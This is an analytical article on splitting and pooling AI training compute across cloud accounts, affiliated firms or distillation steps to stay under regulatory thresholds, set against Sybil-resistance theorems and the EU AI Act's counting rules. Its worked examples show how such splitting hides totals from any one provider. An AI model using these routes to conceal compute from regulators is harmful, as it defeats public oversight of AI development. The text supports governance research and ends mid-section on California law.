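# Splitting and Pooling Compute to Stay Under AI Training Thresholds: What Sybil-Resistance Theory Does and Does Not Show

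## Compute thresholds, rented capacity and Sybil attacks

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which an AI developer has a legal duty, such as notifying a regulator. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations, and a United States executive order, since revoked, set one at 10^26. A compute cap is a stricter limit that nobody may exceed, at least without permission. Either limit works only if someone adds up the right computations. A developer who divides a large training run among several accounts might stay below the limit in each, and so might several developers who combine small holdings into one run. Since 2002, computer scientists have studied a similar problem called the Sybil attack, in which one participant in a network poses as many. They have proved theorems about the resources such an attack requires, but for networks that look rather different from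 the market in AI chips.

### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts its training data well. This mostly involves multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled.

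There are two standard ways to estimate the total. One counts the arithmetic. For a typical language model,

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research group that tracks AI development, explains where the six comes from. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters, costs twice as much again. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the AI Act, gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

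The other method starts from the hardware:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or the network, and Epoch AI puts the usual figure for large runs at 30–50%. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 teraFLOP (989 × 10^12 FLOP) per second, together perform about 3.96 × 10^18 FLOP per second. They reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 293.

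These figures depend on their assumptions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, estimates that a run of 10^22 FLOP on 16 H100s would take around one week. With the speed and utilisation above, it would take 18 days. The difference is probably due to the number format, since an H100 processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers assumed in the 989 figure. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, and accepts either method if the provider's best judgement is that the estimate is within 30% of the true value.

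### Why regulators count compute

Developers plan large training runs in detail, so they can calculate the compute before a run ends and usually before it starts. A duty can therefore apply while there is still time to take precautions. Training compute also roughly tracks capability, since according to scaling laws a model's prediction error falls steadily as compute grows. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, adds that cost rises with compute, which keeps small firms and universities out of scope, and that a cloud provider can check the amount of compute without seeing a customer's data or model design. Heim would use the threshold to trigger closer scrutiny and later evaluations to judge whether a model is dangerous.

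Heim also considers training compute hard to circumvent, because a developer who uses less of it gets a weaker model. This holds for a developer who actually cuts compute. Splitting keeps the total the same and changes only who appears to have used it, so the final model may be nearly as strong as one trained without splitting.

Proposals for international agreements go further than the laws now in force. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of eight such proposals, distinguishes strict thresholds, above which an activity is prohibited, from regulated thresholds, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. The four proposals that give numbers set the strict training threshold at values from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Developers would have more reason to split training under a prohibition, where splitting might be the only way to train the model, than under a reporting duty, where staying below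 the threshold saves them some paperwork and scrutiny.

The main objection to counting compute is that a FLOP yields more capability every year. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold for the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^25 in a little over two years at the low end of that range, and in about seven months at the high end. A developer who would have to split a run today to stay below the threshold could then train an equally capable model below it without splitting.

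Compute spent after training further weakens the link between training compute and capability. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples many answers. Neither the European nor the American threshold attaches any duty to that extra compute. The AI company Cohere made a broader case in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), citing data quality and small models that outperform much larger ones, and warned that thresholds give developers a reason to game the number. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most appropriate measure for now. These objections concern where to set the threshold and whether compute is the right thing to count, so they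 would apply even if nobody split a training run.

The number of models above the thresholds is growing quickly. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP. It estimated that two of them, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were above 10^26, though the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative. Another 22 models were probably below 10^25, but Epoch could not rule out that they were above it. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch infers compute from test scores. This method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so an outsider often cannot tell from a model's performance whether its training compute exceeded a threshold.

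Those counts are more than a year old, and forecasts from the same period showed steep growth. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gave median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would pass the European threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

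### Accounts, companies and clusters

A data centre for training advanced models holds tens of thousands of chips, and many developers rent that capacity instead of building it. The usual arrangement is called infrastructure as a service. The customer opens an account with a provider such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, reserves chips, runs its own software on them and pays for the time. Some large AI companies run their own data centres or have close partnerships with one provider. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of all operational AI compute at the end of 2025.

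Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined what a cloud provider can learn about its customers' work. From billing information and basic technical data on how its hardware runs, a provider can probably tell whether a large job is training a model and how much compute the job uses. It normally cannot see the code or the training data. An invoice alone is enough to calculate the maximum FLOP a customer can have performed (chips × time × peak speed), but only on the chips listed in that invoice.

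Accounts, legal persons and physical clusters are easily confused. An account is an entry in a provider's billing system. A legal person is a company or individual on whom a law can impose duties, and a cluster is a set of chips in one place with fast links between them. One company can hold accounts with several providers, and a corporate group can contain many companies. A cluster can serve many customers at once, and a training run can use several clusters.

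Suppose a developer splits a run of 10^26 FLOP evenly among eleven accounts, each with a different provider. Each account uses about 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so no provider's records show a run above 10^25 FLOP, even though all the records are accurate. Only someone who knows that the accounts are being used for the same run can work out the total. The developer may still have a legal duty based on that total, depending on whether the applicable law counts compute by model, customer or cluster. But that duty would be hard to enforce because, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical means of checking that developers have disclosed their runs and reported the compute accurately.

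### Sybil attacks

Douceur (2002) named the general problem in *The Sybil Attack*. He was writing about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store or process data for one another without a central server. Such a network might protect a file by keeping copies with several participants, but the protection fails if those participants are really the same one. Douceur therefore distinguished an entity, an actual participant, from an identity, the name under which a participant appears to others. In a Sybil attack, one entity forges multiple identities.

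Douceur's negative result assumes that no central, trusted authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different entity. Under that condition, a Sybil attack is always possible, except under assumptions he considered unrealistic for large networks, such as nearly equal resources for everyone. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach with the potential to eliminate such attacks completely, although someone must make sure that each entity receives exactly one certificate, which in practice takes manual or in-person checks. Douceur observed that networks can also rely on an authority tacitly. Those that identify computers by their internet addresses, for example, depend on the body that allocates the addresses. Company registers and cloud providers' identity checks might play a similar part in the market for compute, so it is far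 from clear that his condition holds there.

Without an authority to verify identities, a network can test for resources instead. Douceur considered giving every identity its own computational puzzle to solve within a time limit. An entity with ten times the computing power of the weakest participant could still pass as ten participants, but not as a thousand, so the number of identities becomes a rough measure of computing power.

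Proof-of-work, the method behind the digital currency Bitcoin, applies this idea continuously. Anyone may join the network of computers that maintains Bitcoin's record of payments. To add the next block of payments, a computer must find a number that gives a result below a set target when it is combined with the block's data and put through a scrambling function. Trial and error is the only known method, so a participant's chance of success equals its share of all the guesses. Someone who spreads the same machines over a thousand names makes no more guesses and so gains nothing. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) separates the two things a participant pays for: hardware, a stock that lasts from block to block, and energy, a flow that it must buy again for each block.

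Proof-of-stake replaces computing power with money. In Ethereum, the best-known proof-of-stake network, participants lock up some of the network's currency as a stake, and the software selects who adds the next block by a lottery weighted by stake. Dividing a stake among a hundred identities doesn't change the holder's total chance of being selected. Holders can reuse the same stake in later rounds without a large energy bill. Stake can also become concentrated when owners delegate it. Maleki and colleagues note that a single service, Lido, controlled about 30% of all staked Ethereum currency in 2023.

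### Splitting and pooling

In splitting, one actor divides a training run among several accounts, providers or sites. This resembles a Sybil attack because one entity stands behind several identities. In pooling, several actors combine their capacity in one run, and none of them needs a false identity. Ten companies with 1,000 chips each can together train a model that none of them could train alone in the same time. Bitcoin mining pools are a close counterpart, since they coordinate the machines of many separate owners. Maleki and colleagues cite measurements in which the four largest pools routinely controlled more than half of the network's computing power.

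A split run can also be sequential or parallel. In sequential splitting, one account partly trains the model and saves its weights (the current values of its parameters), and the next account continues from there. The sites need to exchange little more than a file at each handover. With 10,000 H100s at a time, as in the earlier example, a run of 10^26 FLOP still takes about 293 days of computing. In parallel splitting, the parts run at the same time and exchange updates. Ten such clusters could in principle finish in 29 days, but only if the connections between them are fast enough.

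A developer can use either sequential or parallel splitting to stay under a limit on the total FLOP recorded for each account. Under a limit on the speed of a cluster, sequential splitting over small clusters achieves nothing that a longer run on one small cluster would not, so a developer who wants to finish quickly has to run several clusters in parallel.

Under proof-of-work and proof-of-stake, extra identities add no influence, because influence depends on the total resource, however its owner divides it. A compute threshold that applies separately to each account rewards extra identities, because each new account gets its own allowance. Maleki and colleagues proved that for certain resources, including mining hardware, an actor can sustain the influence of many participants without paying for it again in every period. AI chips are also hardware that an owner can divide, reuse and lend.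 But a developer who splits a training run wants a trained model, not influence over a network, and a regulator may be able to demand names and records. It is therefore unclear whether theorems about influence in open networks apply to limits on compute.

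## What the Sybil-resistance theorems prove

Research on single actors who pose as many has addressed two questions: how the cost of holding a given amount of influence grows over time, and which rules make it profitable to split a holding among several names or merge several holdings into one. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki et al., 2026) addresses the first. The results on splitting and merging are older and probably more useful for thinking about limits on large holdings.

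### The cost of holding influence

Maleki and colleagues divide time into periods, such as the intervals between blocks. In each period, every identity commits an amount r of a scarce resource, and a function f turns that amount into influence over the network. An identity that commits less than a minimum, r_min, called the activation threshold, has no influence. On Ethereum the threshold is 32 ETH (units of the network's currency), the smallest stake needed to run a validator, a participant that proposes and checks blocks.

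A standard participant commits exactly r_min and so has influence f(r_min). The central quantity, C(s,T), is the least that an actor must spend to have the influence of s standard participants in each of T periods. It has three parts:

C(s,T) = initial purchase + new spending over T periods + h(s,T)

The last part, h(s,T), is the cost of coordinating the operation. New spending excludes anything the actor bought earlier and can reuse. The actor may use any number of identities, because s measures only influence.

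In the paper, growth in this cost is sublinear if C(s,T)/(sT) falls towards zero as s and T both increase, written C(s,T) = o(sT). Growth is linear if the cost always stays above some fixed positive multiple of sT, written Ω(sT).

They assume that h(s,T) is o(sT), and that one more unit of influence adds only o(T) to it. They think mining pools and staking services fit this assumption, with coordination costs that grow roughly as s + T. If someone had to spend ten minutes a day managing each identity, h(s,T) would be proportional to sT, and labour alone would make the growth linear.

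### Four properties and two bounds

The answer depends on whether the resource, together with the rule that turns it into influence, has four properties:

- Divisibility: an owner can divide any amount among any number of identities at no extra cost.
- Additivity: several identities together have the influence that one identity would have with the whole amount, so f(r₁) + … + f(rₙ) = f(r₁ + … + rₙ).
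- Temporal reusability: an amount committed in one period counts again in the next without new spending.
- Identity transferability: an owner can reassign the resource from one identity to another without a proportional cost.

A resource with all four is parallelizable. Additivity is a property of the rule, not of the resource, and it requires influence to be proportional to the amount committed. It can hold only while each part stays above the activation threshold, r_min. For example, a holder of 100 ETH who divides it into four lots of 25 cannot run a single validator.

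The proof of the upper bound is short. Suppose that the resource costs one unit of money per unit. In the first period the actor buys s × r_min units. Because the resource is divisible and the rule additive, these units give the influence of s standard participants, however the actor divides them. Because the resource is reusable, the same units count in every later period and new spending is zero. The actor therefore pays at most the purchase price plus the cost of coordination:

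C(s,T) ≤ s·r_min + h(s,T)

Dividing the right-hand side by sT gives r_min/T + h(s,T)/(sT). The first term goes to zero as T grows, and the second goes to zero by assumption, so C(s,T) = o(sT).

This proof requires only reusability and easy coordination, which is less than the paper's definition includes. It doesn't require transferability, since the actor can keep the same identities throughout. Nor does it require divisibility or additivity, since an actor could buy s separate lots of r_min and give one to each of s identities, which together have influence s × f(r_min) for any function f. Transferability matters earlier, because without it an actor may be unable to gather the resource at all.

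The opposite result concerns throughput-bounded resources. Here each identity participates through a channel of its own, with a limit τ on what it can contribute per period. Nobody can credit the contribution to another identity, and it expires when the period ends. A person who must respond in real time is one of the authors' examples. Each of s identities then has to spend at least r_min in each of T periods:

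C(s,T) ≥ s·T·r_min

This inequality is not quite right as stated, because s is an amount of influence, while the proof uses the number of identities. Suppose f(r) = r² and the limit τ is twice r_min. One identity working at its limit then has the influence of four standard participants but uses the resources of two, which is half the stated minimum. The scaling still holds because each identity's influence has a ceiling, so an actor who wants more influence eventually needs more identities and must spend resources on each of them in every period.

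### Which resources belong to which class

Maleki and colleagues classify the main resources as follows.

| Resource | Divisible | Additive rule | Reusable | Transferable | Growth of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining hardware | yes | yes | yes | yes | o(sT) |
| Energy for mining | yes | yes | no | yes | linear in T |
| Financial stake | yes | yes | yes | yes | o(sT) |
| Trust within a social network | partly | partly | partly | partly | depends on the model |
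| Execution on a particular device | no | no | no | no | Ω(sT) |
| Human participation in real time | no | no | no | no | Ω(sT) |
| Rate-limited participation | no | no | no | no | Ω(sT), on one condition |

The condition in the last row is that each rate limit applies to a channel that its owner cannot transfer. If a limit applies only to an account, an actor can get around it by opening more accounts. A compute threshold applied per account has the same weakness.

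The entry for devices is doubtful. A few months earlier, *Proof of Commitment* (Maleki, Sainz and Legarda, 2026) listed trusted hardware among the parallelizable resources, with sublinear cost. Someone who buys a thousand secure devices pays once and can use them for years, so the earlier classification seems better unless each device needs new spending in every period. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* acknowledges that owners can rent out such devices or let others operate them remotely, which would weaken the bound further.

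Human time fits the throughput-bounded class more naturally. *Proof of Commitment* proposes a network in which every identity must regularly answer challenges that take a person's attention. If each identity has to answer 5 challenges a day and one person can answer 50, that person can sustain ten identities, and 1,000 identities need the work of 100 people every day. Each extra identity therefore requires more human work, but the scheme does not limit each person to one. It depends on challenges that people can answer within a time limit and software cannot, and the paper lists progress in automation as a threat to that assumption. An actor could also hire people or buy verified identities from them, and the model does not cover these markets.

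### Partial cases and combinations

Maleki and colleagues derive what they call the Resource Substitution Principle from the two bounds. A mechanism can make cost grow as Ω(sT) only if it uses a resource and a rule that lack at least one of the four properties. Protocol changes that preserve all four cannot produce that growth.

The principle's condition is necessary but not sufficient. If a network replaced an additive rule with f(r) = √r, for example, an actor could still buy r_min once for each of s identities and use it indefinitely. Similarly, a licence that people must obtain once, in person, is neither divisible nor transferable, but the cost of holding it does not grow with time. To get linear cost, a designer has to remove reusability in particular or make coordination expensive.

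Many real resources have these properties only in part. Maleki and colleagues leave a general theory of such cases open, but simple cases can be worked out from the definitions. If a resource lasts for k periods before its owner must replace it, the actor buys s·r_min units about T/k times, for a total of about s·T·r_min/k units. With k = 1,000, this is a thousandth of what the actor would need without any reuse, but over horizons much longer than k the total is again proportional to sT. Mining hardware is an example, because it wears out or becomes obsolete.

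In another partial case, only a share α of the resource can be reused and transferred. If each identity must renew the rest in every period, the renewed part alone requires (1 − α)·s·T·r_min. Even at α = 0.99, this amount grows linearly, at a hundredth of the full rate.

A lemma on hybrid systems covers mechanisms that combine two resources, such as stake and human participation. If the two costs add up and every unit of influence requires some of the throughput-bounded resource, the total cost still has a lower bound of Ω(sT). If only a share β of the influence requires that resource, the bound may become Ω(β·sT), but the paper gives no general proof of this.

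The reasoning for the hybrid case also limits what the upper bound implies for Bitcoin, because mining hardware produces no guesses without electricity. If a unit of mining power costs p to buy and e to run for one period, then s units cost s(p + eT) over T periods, plus coordination costs. Over a long horizon, only the hardware cost per period falls, so the total is close to e·sT and the cost of proof-of-work as a whole is linear.

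*Modeling Resources in Permissionless Longest-chain Total-order Broadcast* (2022) had already distinguished reusable resources from "burnable" ones, which are used up, so their cost adds up over time. It concludes that extending a blockchain is inherently more expensive with a burnable resource. *Nakamoto Consensus from Multiple Resources* (2025) summarises this classification as counting stake and storage space as reusable and computational work as burnable. Maleki and colleagues mainly add the statement about how cost scales with s and T together.

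### What "sublinear" means in practice

Maleki and colleagues give the example of an actor who wants the influence of 300,000 Ethereum validators. At 32 ETH each, the actor must stake 9.6 million ETH, whether for a day or for ten years. The stake averages 32 ETH per validator per day if held for one day, about 0.088 ETH if held for a year, and about 0.009 ETH if held for ten years.

"Sublinear" refers only to this falling average. The cost is still linear in s, so doubling the influence doubles the cost to 19.2 million ETH. At T = 1, a parallelizable resource has no advantage over a throughput-bounded one, because both require about s·r_min.

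The theorem also gives no reason to think that one actor posing as many people pays less than that many separate people would. If 300,000 people each ran one validator, together they would also put up 9.6 million ETH once. C(s,T) measures the price of acquiring and keeping the resource, which hardly depends on how many people own it, apart from coordination.

The definition also treats the stake as money spent. Stakers can normally withdraw their stake later, so they give up only the return it could have earned elsewhere. At 3% a year, the holder of 9.6 million ETH forgoes 288,000 ETH annually. More generally, if ρ is the return per period, holding the stake costs ρ·s·T·r_min, which is proportional to sT. Once this forgone return is counted, the costs of stake and throughput-bounded resources scale the same way and differ only by a constant factor.

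That factor can still be large in practice. At 3% a year, ρ is about 0.00008 per day, so a resource that its owner must buy again every day would cost roughly 12,000 times as much to hold as a stake of the same price. Ethereum also pays rewards to both large and small stakers, which offset some or all of the return they forgo.

The figures in *Scarcity Is Not Enough* plot the theorem's formulas for an assumed coordination cost of h(s,T) = s + T. The paper states that the figures are not empirical measurements, so they don't provide separate evidence for the theorem. With this coordination cost, C(s,T)/(sT) equals (r_min + 1)/T + 1/s, so the ratio approaches zero only if s and T both grow. For an actor who wants the influence of ten participants (s = 10), it never falls below one tenth. Another figure compares actors with 400, 700 and 1,000 identities facing 200 honest participants. The three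 curves coincide because their formula does not contain the number of identities.

### The extra cost of being one person

In *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains*, Kwon, Liu and colleagues (2019) study the difference between one actor with many names and many separate actors. They define the Sybil cost as how much more one participant pays to run several nodes (computers that take part in the network) than separate participants would pay in total to run the same number, one each. If ten people each pay 100 to run a node, they pay 1,000 in total. The Sybil cost is zero if one person also pays 1,000 to run ten nodes, and 500 if that person pays 1,500.

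By this definition, a Sybil cost exists only if the cost of a node depends on whether its owner has others. A registration puzzle does not create one, however hard it is, because every node has to solve it, whoever owns it. A trusted third party that tracks real identities could impose a Sybil cost, but Kwon and colleagues knew of no way to do so in a network without such a party.

They wanted to know whether a blockchain can bring its participants to roughly equal power. Their measure has three parameters: at least m participants run nodes, and the most powerful of them has at most 1 + ε times the power of the one at the δ-th percentile. Full decentralization means a large m with ε and δ both zero. They showed that a system reaches the chosen level with probability 1 if it meets four conditions:

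- At least m nodes earn a net profit.
- Participants do not gain by delegating their resources until fewer than m of them run nodes.
- No participant above the δ-th percentile gains by running several nodes instead of one.
- The ratio between the power of the richest node and that of the node at the δ-th percentile settles at or below 1 + ε.

One way to narrow the gap is to make each node's expected reward proportional to the square root of its resources. A node with 100 times the resources of another then earns only 10 times as much, so the smaller node grows faster relative to its size. But the owner of the large node can split it into 100 equal nodes, which together earn 100 times as much as the small node. The scheme works only if the Sybil cost is at least as large as the gain from splitting.

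Kwon and colleagues also considered shrinking the total reward when the number of nodes rises. This removes the incentive to split, but participants then gain by delegating their resources to a few large nodes.

Without a Sybil cost, they proved, a rule can reward every node and encourage neither splitting nor delegation only if it has the form

reward = F(total resources) × own resources

where F is a positive function of the network's total. Every participant's holdings then grow at the same expected rate, and a poor participant can catch up with a rich one only by luck. In one of their calculations, the poorer participant starts with a ten-thousandth of the richest one's resources, and nobody can gain more than a tenth of the richest one's initial holding in one period. The chance that they ever become equal is below about 1 in 100,000, even with unlimited time. In the Bitcoin mining pool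 that Kwon and colleagues examined, the largest miner had nearly 16,000 times the computing power of the median one.

Their survey of the 100 largest cryptocurrencies found that systems without a gatekeeper had at best partial Sybil costs. In four of the 11 that used delegated proof-of-stake, where stakeholders vote for a fixed number of nodes, an owner of several nodes might face a penalty but could avoid it by pretending the nodes belonged to different people.

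### Rules that reward splitting or merging

The square-root rule is an example of a concave rule, which gives less for each additional unit. Suppose that someone with r units divides them equally among n accounts, and that each account receives the square root of its holding. The total is

n × √(r/n) = √(nr)

or √n times what a single account would receive. With 100 units, one account gets 10, four accounts of 25 get 20 between them, and 100 accounts of one unit get 100. An activation threshold limits the gain, because no account can be smaller than r_min. Under a convex rule such as f(r) = r², which gives more for each additional unit, owners gain by merging instead.

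Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, asked which rules reward neither. They considered a single block with a reward of one unit, and n miners with computing power h₁ to hₙ, expressed as whole numbers. An allocation rule assigns each miner a non-negative expected reward. Their main theorem uses four axioms:

- Symmetry: rewards depend on the miners' computing power and not on their names or order.
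- Strong budget balance: the rewards always add up to exactly one.
- Sybil-proofness: if a miner is replaced by several miners with at most the same total power, they receive no more in total than the original miner did.
- Weak collusion-proofness: if several miners merge, with at most their combined power, and share the reward in proportion to what each had, at least one of them does no better than before.

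The only rule that satisfies all four is the proportional one, xᵢ = hᵢ/(h₁ + … + hₙ), which Bitcoin uses. The proof is by induction on the number of miners whose power exceeds 1. If every miner has power 1, symmetry and budget balance give each of them 1/n. Otherwise, some miner has power hᵢ greater than 1 in a network with total power m. Replacing it with hᵢ miners of power 1 leaves one fewer miner with power above 1, so by the induction hypothesis each of the new miners receives 1/m.

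If the large miner originally received more than hᵢ/m, the small miners would gain by merging, which collusion-proofness rules out. If the large miner received less, it would gain by splitting, which Sybil-proofness rules out. It must therefore receive exactly hᵢ/m. The same reasoning applies to every large miner, and symmetry and budget balance then determine the rewards of the small ones.

Other rules can fail by rewarding splitting or merging. If rewards are proportional to the square root of power, two miners with power 4 each receive half. If one of them splits into four miners of power 1, the four together receive 4/(4 + 2), or two thirds. If rewards are proportional to the square of power, two miners with power 1 competing with a rival of power 2 receive a sixth each, or a third in total. If they merge, they receive half.

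Chen and colleagues also examined rules that may withhold part of the reward. Under a somewhat stronger version of collusion-proofness, the only possible rules are proportional ones multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. This factor depends on total power and never falls as that total rises. Apart from the restrictions on the factor, Kwon and colleagues had found the same form. In *Bitcoin*, Leshno and Strack (2020) reached a parallel result from three axioms: anonymity, no incentive to consolidate and no incentive to assume fake identities. Every protocol that satisfies these axioms must have Bitcoin's reward scheme.

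The theorem of Chen and colleagues assumes that miners care only about their average reward. Most people prefer a steady income to a lottery with the same average, which gives them a reason to pool even under the proportional rule. Suppose two miners each have a 1% chance of winning a reward of 1, and value an amount p at √p. Alone, each has an expected utility of 0.01. If they pool, they have a 2% chance of winning half the reward each, which raises each miner's expected utility to 0.02 × √0.5, or about 0.014.

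Chen and colleagues proved that if all miners are risk-averse in the same way, no symmetric rule that awards the whole prize by lottery can prevent both splitting and merging, unless it pays nothing. The network can avoid this problem by dividing each reward in fixed proportions instead of holding a lottery.

### Two recent impossibility results

Penalties, like rewards, can encourage splitting. In restaking, participants pledge the same stake to several services, and a network confiscates ("slashes") some of it if they attack a service. Chitra, Penna and Schneider (2025), in *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, distinguish attacks that use only one of an actor's identities from attacks that use several.

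If the network confiscates everything an attacking identity holds, an actor with 200 ETH who needs only 100 for an attack can save the other 100 by placing it under another name. One remedy is to reduce each attacking identity's penalty by the amount of stake the attack did not need. Holding stake back then brings no benefit, but an actor who attacks under several names receives the reduction several times. In an example from Chitra and colleagues, a participant with a stake of 1.5 loses 1.33 when attacking under one name but only 0.99 when attacking under three.

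Their theorem shows that no penalty rule meeting three conditions can remove the incentive for both kinds of attack in every network. First, the total penalty must not depend on how an attacker divides a given stake among identities that behave alike. Second, it must reduce the attacking stake to the level each service can tolerate. Third, nobody's penalty may be negative or exceed their stake. The difficulty arises when services differ, because an attacker can then gain by holding back stake that would otherwise incur the stricter service's penalty. Approving identities in advance does not change the result.

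*Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2025) studies how to measure inequality when people can divide their wealth among several accounts. Economists expect a measure of inequality to satisfy the transfer principle, which says that measured inequality must fall when a richer person gives money to a poorer one without becoming the poorer of the two. A Sybil-proof measure must also give the same value however people divide their wealth.

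These requirements conflict. Someone who owns all the wealth in an economy could split it between two accounts evenly or 90/10. The second arrangement is more unequal by the transfer principle, but a Sybil-proof measure must treat them as the same. Splitting can also make an equal society look unequal. If two people have 10 each and one of them divides it into accounts of 9 and 1, the Gini coefficient, a standard inequality measure that runs from 0 to 1, rises from 0 to 0.3.

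Yaish and colleagues proved that every Sybil-proof measure depends on total wealth alone. For a given total, such a measure has the same value whether one person owns everything or everyone owns an equal share.

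## What the law counts: the model, the customer or the cluster

Splitting a training run helps a developer stay under a limit only if the limit applies to each part separately. The compute thresholds enacted in the European Union, California and New York apply to all the computation behind a model, so dividing a run among accounts leaves the legal total unchanged, though it can make a breach harder to discover. Limits on customers or on clusters of chips are more vulnerable to splitting. The main examples are an American proposal on cloud customers, a revoked executive order and a draft treaty.

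### The European count

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The provider is the person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. A provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, based on its capabilities or impact.

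In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets "model" broadly. A model's life begins with the large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general abilities. Any later development by the provider, or by others on its behalf, is part of the same model. This count does not depend on which accounts or data centres did the work.

Suppose a developer needs 2 × 10^25 FLOP and divides the run evenly among five accounts, each with a different cloud provider. Each account records 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold. The legal total is still

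5 × (4 × 10^24) = 2 × 10^25 FLOP

or twice the threshold. This holds for sequential and parallel splitting alike, because the guidelines include the compute behind any weights that a developer merges, averages or uses as a starting point.

The Commission also expects providers to estimate the total before the large run starts. A provider whose estimate exceeds the threshold has at most two weeks to notify the Commission. A provider whose estimate is lower must keep monitoring its compute use throughout the model's life. The developer in the example knows that the five parts will together exceed 10^25 FLOP, so the duty to notify arises before training begins on the first account.

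However, the provider does the measuring, and the Commission could not discover the breach from any one cloud company's records. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, which enforces these rules within the Commission, sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so an employee who knows about all five accounts could report their combined compute.

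The guidelines do not bind providers or courts. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes them as the interpretation that will guide enforcement, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The five-account example probably doesn't depend on the guidelines, because the word "cumulative" is in the Act itself. The rules on merged weights and on later changes by other companies depend more on the Commission's reading.

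### Independent modifiers and distillation

Later training by an independent company follows a different rule. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indication of such a change.

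This leaves a possible gap just below the threshold. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and company B, acting independently, trains it further with 2.7 × 10^24. The final model took 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP in total. But A's model stayed below the threshold, and B used only 30% as much compute as A, so B would not normally count as the provider of a new model. On this reading, neither company has to notify the Commission.

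The gap closes if B acts on A's behalf, as when a developer trains through its own shell companies or contractors, because the whole 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP then counts towards A's model. The one-third criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could find that B had changed the model significantly with less compute. If B passed the one-third mark, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, it would become the provider of the modified model and would have to count the compute used to train the weights it inherited.

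If B neither knows nor can estimate how much compute A used, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold for becoming a provider. For an original model without systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22, and B would have used about 80 times that amount. For a model with systemic risk, it is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

Some computation doesn't enter the European total at all, even when the provider pays for it. The guidelines leave out:

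- training the parent model in distillation, where a developer trains one model to imitate another
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score a model's answers during training
- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and other tests that do not improve the model
- experiments that help only through what the researchers learn from them.

Distillation matters most for splitting because it lowers the compute legally counted for each model, which opening more accounts does not do. A developer could train a parent model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, then use another 6 × 10^24 FLOP to teach a second model from it. The developer has used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but each model is counted separately and falls below the threshold. The second model may be less capable than one trained directly with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

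The exemption covers only the parent's training. If the parent generates private training data for the second model, the compute used to generate it counts, even for data the developer throws away. A developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

### California, New York and the federal bill

California also counts by model, with a threshold ten times as high. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. A run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations therefore exceeds the threshold even if the developer splits it across twelve accounts or calls the last part fine-tuning.

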